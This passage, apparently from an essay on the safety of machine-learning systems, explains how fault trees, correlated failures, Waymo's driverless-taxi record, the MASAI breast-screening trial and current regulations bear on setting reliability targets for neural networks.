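### How the rest of the system changes the target

Few high-stakes systems depend on a network alone. Zhao stresses that safety depends on the whole system, including its backups and the people who supervise it. Dong and colleagues therefore start from the accidents a system must avoid and work backwards. In their main case, a simulated underwater vehicle inspects pipes and other equipment. They list what could go wrong in each part, draw a fault tree (a diagram of which combinations of faults lead to an accident), and use it to calculate how often the network can be allowed to misclassify an object.

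A simple fault tree multiplies three numbers:

accident rate = how often danger arises × chance that the network misses it × chance that the backup also misses it.

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 hours, and the network and the backup each fail in one of every 1,000 such situations. If their failures are independent, an accident happens once in a billion hours. To support the network's one-in-1,000 failure rate, a developer has to show only that it handles about 3,000 dangerous situations without a failure, and that many can be staged on a test track.

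The reliability of programs that vote depends on whether their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs, each wrong on one input in a million. If the programs run once a second and their errors are independent, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. If their errors tend to occur together, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

Experiments show that separately written programs do fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others.

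Suppose 1% of scans are hard, and each of two networks misses a random 10% of the hard scans and none of the rest. Each network then misses one scan in 1,000. If their errors were independent across all scans, both would miss the same scan one time in a million. Because all the errors fall on the hard scans, both miss the same scan one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Networks may do worse than this under attack, because perturbations computed to fool one network often fool another, even when the two were trained on separate images.

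A developer can't easily test for independence either. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A different kind of backup is better than a second network. For instance, radar doesn't depend on visible light, so it can detect an obstacle that glare hides from a camera, though heavy rain may affect both.

The reliability target can also be lower if a monitor stops the system when something looks wrong and stopping is safe. An industrial robot can halt within a second, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Human review can lower the target too. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of a network's errors, the network can make ten times as many errors and cause the same harm. That catch rate has to come from a test of the reviewer working with the network, because the reviewer gets no warning of an error caused by an invisible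 change to the input, and people who seldom find a mistake may stop looking closely.

According to Zhao, how to get from a network's measured robustness to a claim about the system is still an open research question. Each estimate is uncertain, and the developer has to carry that uncertainty through the calculation. If the developer multiplies only the three best estimates in the fault tree, the result doesn't reflect the possibility that all three are too low.

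### The record of driverless taxis

Field records measure the whole system under real conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published one of the largest. Its researchers compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, but the margin of error was wide because there were so few of these crashes.

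This is good evidence that the service injured fewer people than human drivers would have on those roads. It is weak evidence about deaths alone, because at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have caused only 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human figure. The comparison also depends on whether Waymo's own researchers adjusted correctly for differences in roads and crash reporting.

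A good overall safety record can hide dangerous faults, as two Waymo recalls show. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 cars after some had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed. In December 2025, it issued another recall because cars had passed stopped school buses, a fault that the US road safety regulator had been investigating since October. Such events were too rare, or too seldom led to injury, to have much effect on the overall record, but they could have killed a child.

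The record doesn't establish how reliable the cars' neural networks are. The cars also rely on radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and detailed maps, drive only in chosen areas, and can get advice from people at a remote centre. A low crash rate could therefore mean that the networks rarely fail or that other parts of the system compensate when they do. The software also changed during those 56.7 million miles, so the crash rate combines results from different versions. Ordinary trips also don't show how the cars would respond to someone trying to fool them.

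### A randomised trial in breast screening

Medical researchers can test the whole system more directly by assigning patients at random. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with about 106,000 women who came for mammograms in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, a network gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

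| Result | With the network | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled for tests | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row, on cancers that appeared between screenings, is the most important. These include cancers the radiologists missed, whereas finding more cancers at screening is no benefit if the extra ones would never have caused harm. There were 82 in one group and 93 in the other. That difference could be chance, but the trial ruled out, at its 95% standard, an increase of more than about 18% in the rate from using the network. So radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers.

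The trial doesn't show that the network could work alone, since a radiologist looked at every examination. If the network gave a low score to a woman with cancer, the radiologist could still find the tumour, and comparing the two groups doesn't show how often this happened. The trial used one company's software in one country's screening programme. A hospital with different machines or a later version of the software would have to argue that the result still applies. The trial also didn't test the network on images altered to fool it.

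Because the trial was randomised, its two groups of women differed only by chance, whereas the taxi study had to adjust for differences between the groups it compared. But cancers between screenings were still rare. The trial recorded 175, enough to detect a large change in the rate but not a change of a few per cent. Ruling out a 5% increase would have taken a trial more than ten times as large.

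### What the rules require

Standards for safety-critical software have long called for more reliability than anyone can show. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also says ultra-high reliability is hard to prove this way. An annex lists how many hours or uses without failure would support each level, but it isn't binding.

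Littlewood and Strigini criticized how civil aviation certified software. In their summary, the rules demanded a very low failure probability, accepted that nobody could prove it, and instead certified software on the basis of good development practice, which was insufficient. They found little hard evidence of how much such practice improves reliability. Ashmore expects standards to keep omitting any explicit requirement to measure software reliability, because measurement isn't practical in every case. He warns that a developer who merely follows a standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

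Rules written for machine learning take the same path. They tell developers to deal with robustness but leave the numbers to them.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | General numerical threshold for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | None |
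| Concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency (2024) | A defined range of operating conditions, and evidence that the trained model is stable and robust within it | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles (2024) | Safety requirements for the AI part derived from those for the vehicle, and a documented argument that it meets them | None |
| Guidance on medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (2024–2025) | Evidence of performance for the intended use, plans for monitoring, and an optional plan for updates that the agency can approve in advance | None |

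Article 15 leaves out a number for good reason. A perturbation budget for images would be meaningless for a hearing aid, and the acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does and what else would prevent that harm. But without a number, a developer can meet the requirement with a weak test, because "appropriate" could mean either 99% accuracy on mildly blurred pictures or a proof that no change within a budget alters the decision.

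*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes how a company could set a robustness target and test a network against it, using a process from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. The company first states how far the network's performance may fall under a disturbance of a given strength, such as blur. Engineers then disturb the test data and check whether the drop in performance stays within that limit. If the network narrowly misses the target, they may reduce the disturbance until it passes and report the level it can tolerate.

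That last step is sound only if someone compares the reported level with the conditions of use. Suppose a factory's cameras vibrate enough to blur pictures by three pixels, but the network passes only up to two. Its tolerance is known, but it is unfit for that factory. The programme tried the process on weld inspection and other industrial tasks but kept the results confidential, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the targets were.

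Regulators have some principles for choosing a target. One, which Dong and colleagues propose for systems with machine learning, is that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. In breast screening, this means comparing the new system with the two radiologists, and the MASAI trial tested almost exactly this. Another principle is that developers must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a developer who could halve a network's failures at little cost would have to do so, even if the network was already safer than a person.

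When no one can prove in advance that a system meets its reliability target, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest choices for society: keep the system out of use, or accept a less strict requirement for the first years and say openly that this is a decision about acceptable risk. Kalra and Paddock favour rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, and pilot schemes in which companies, insurers and governments share the liability. A pilot of 1 million trips without a serious failure would support a claim of at most three serious failures per million trips, which might justify 10 million more trips but not a billion.
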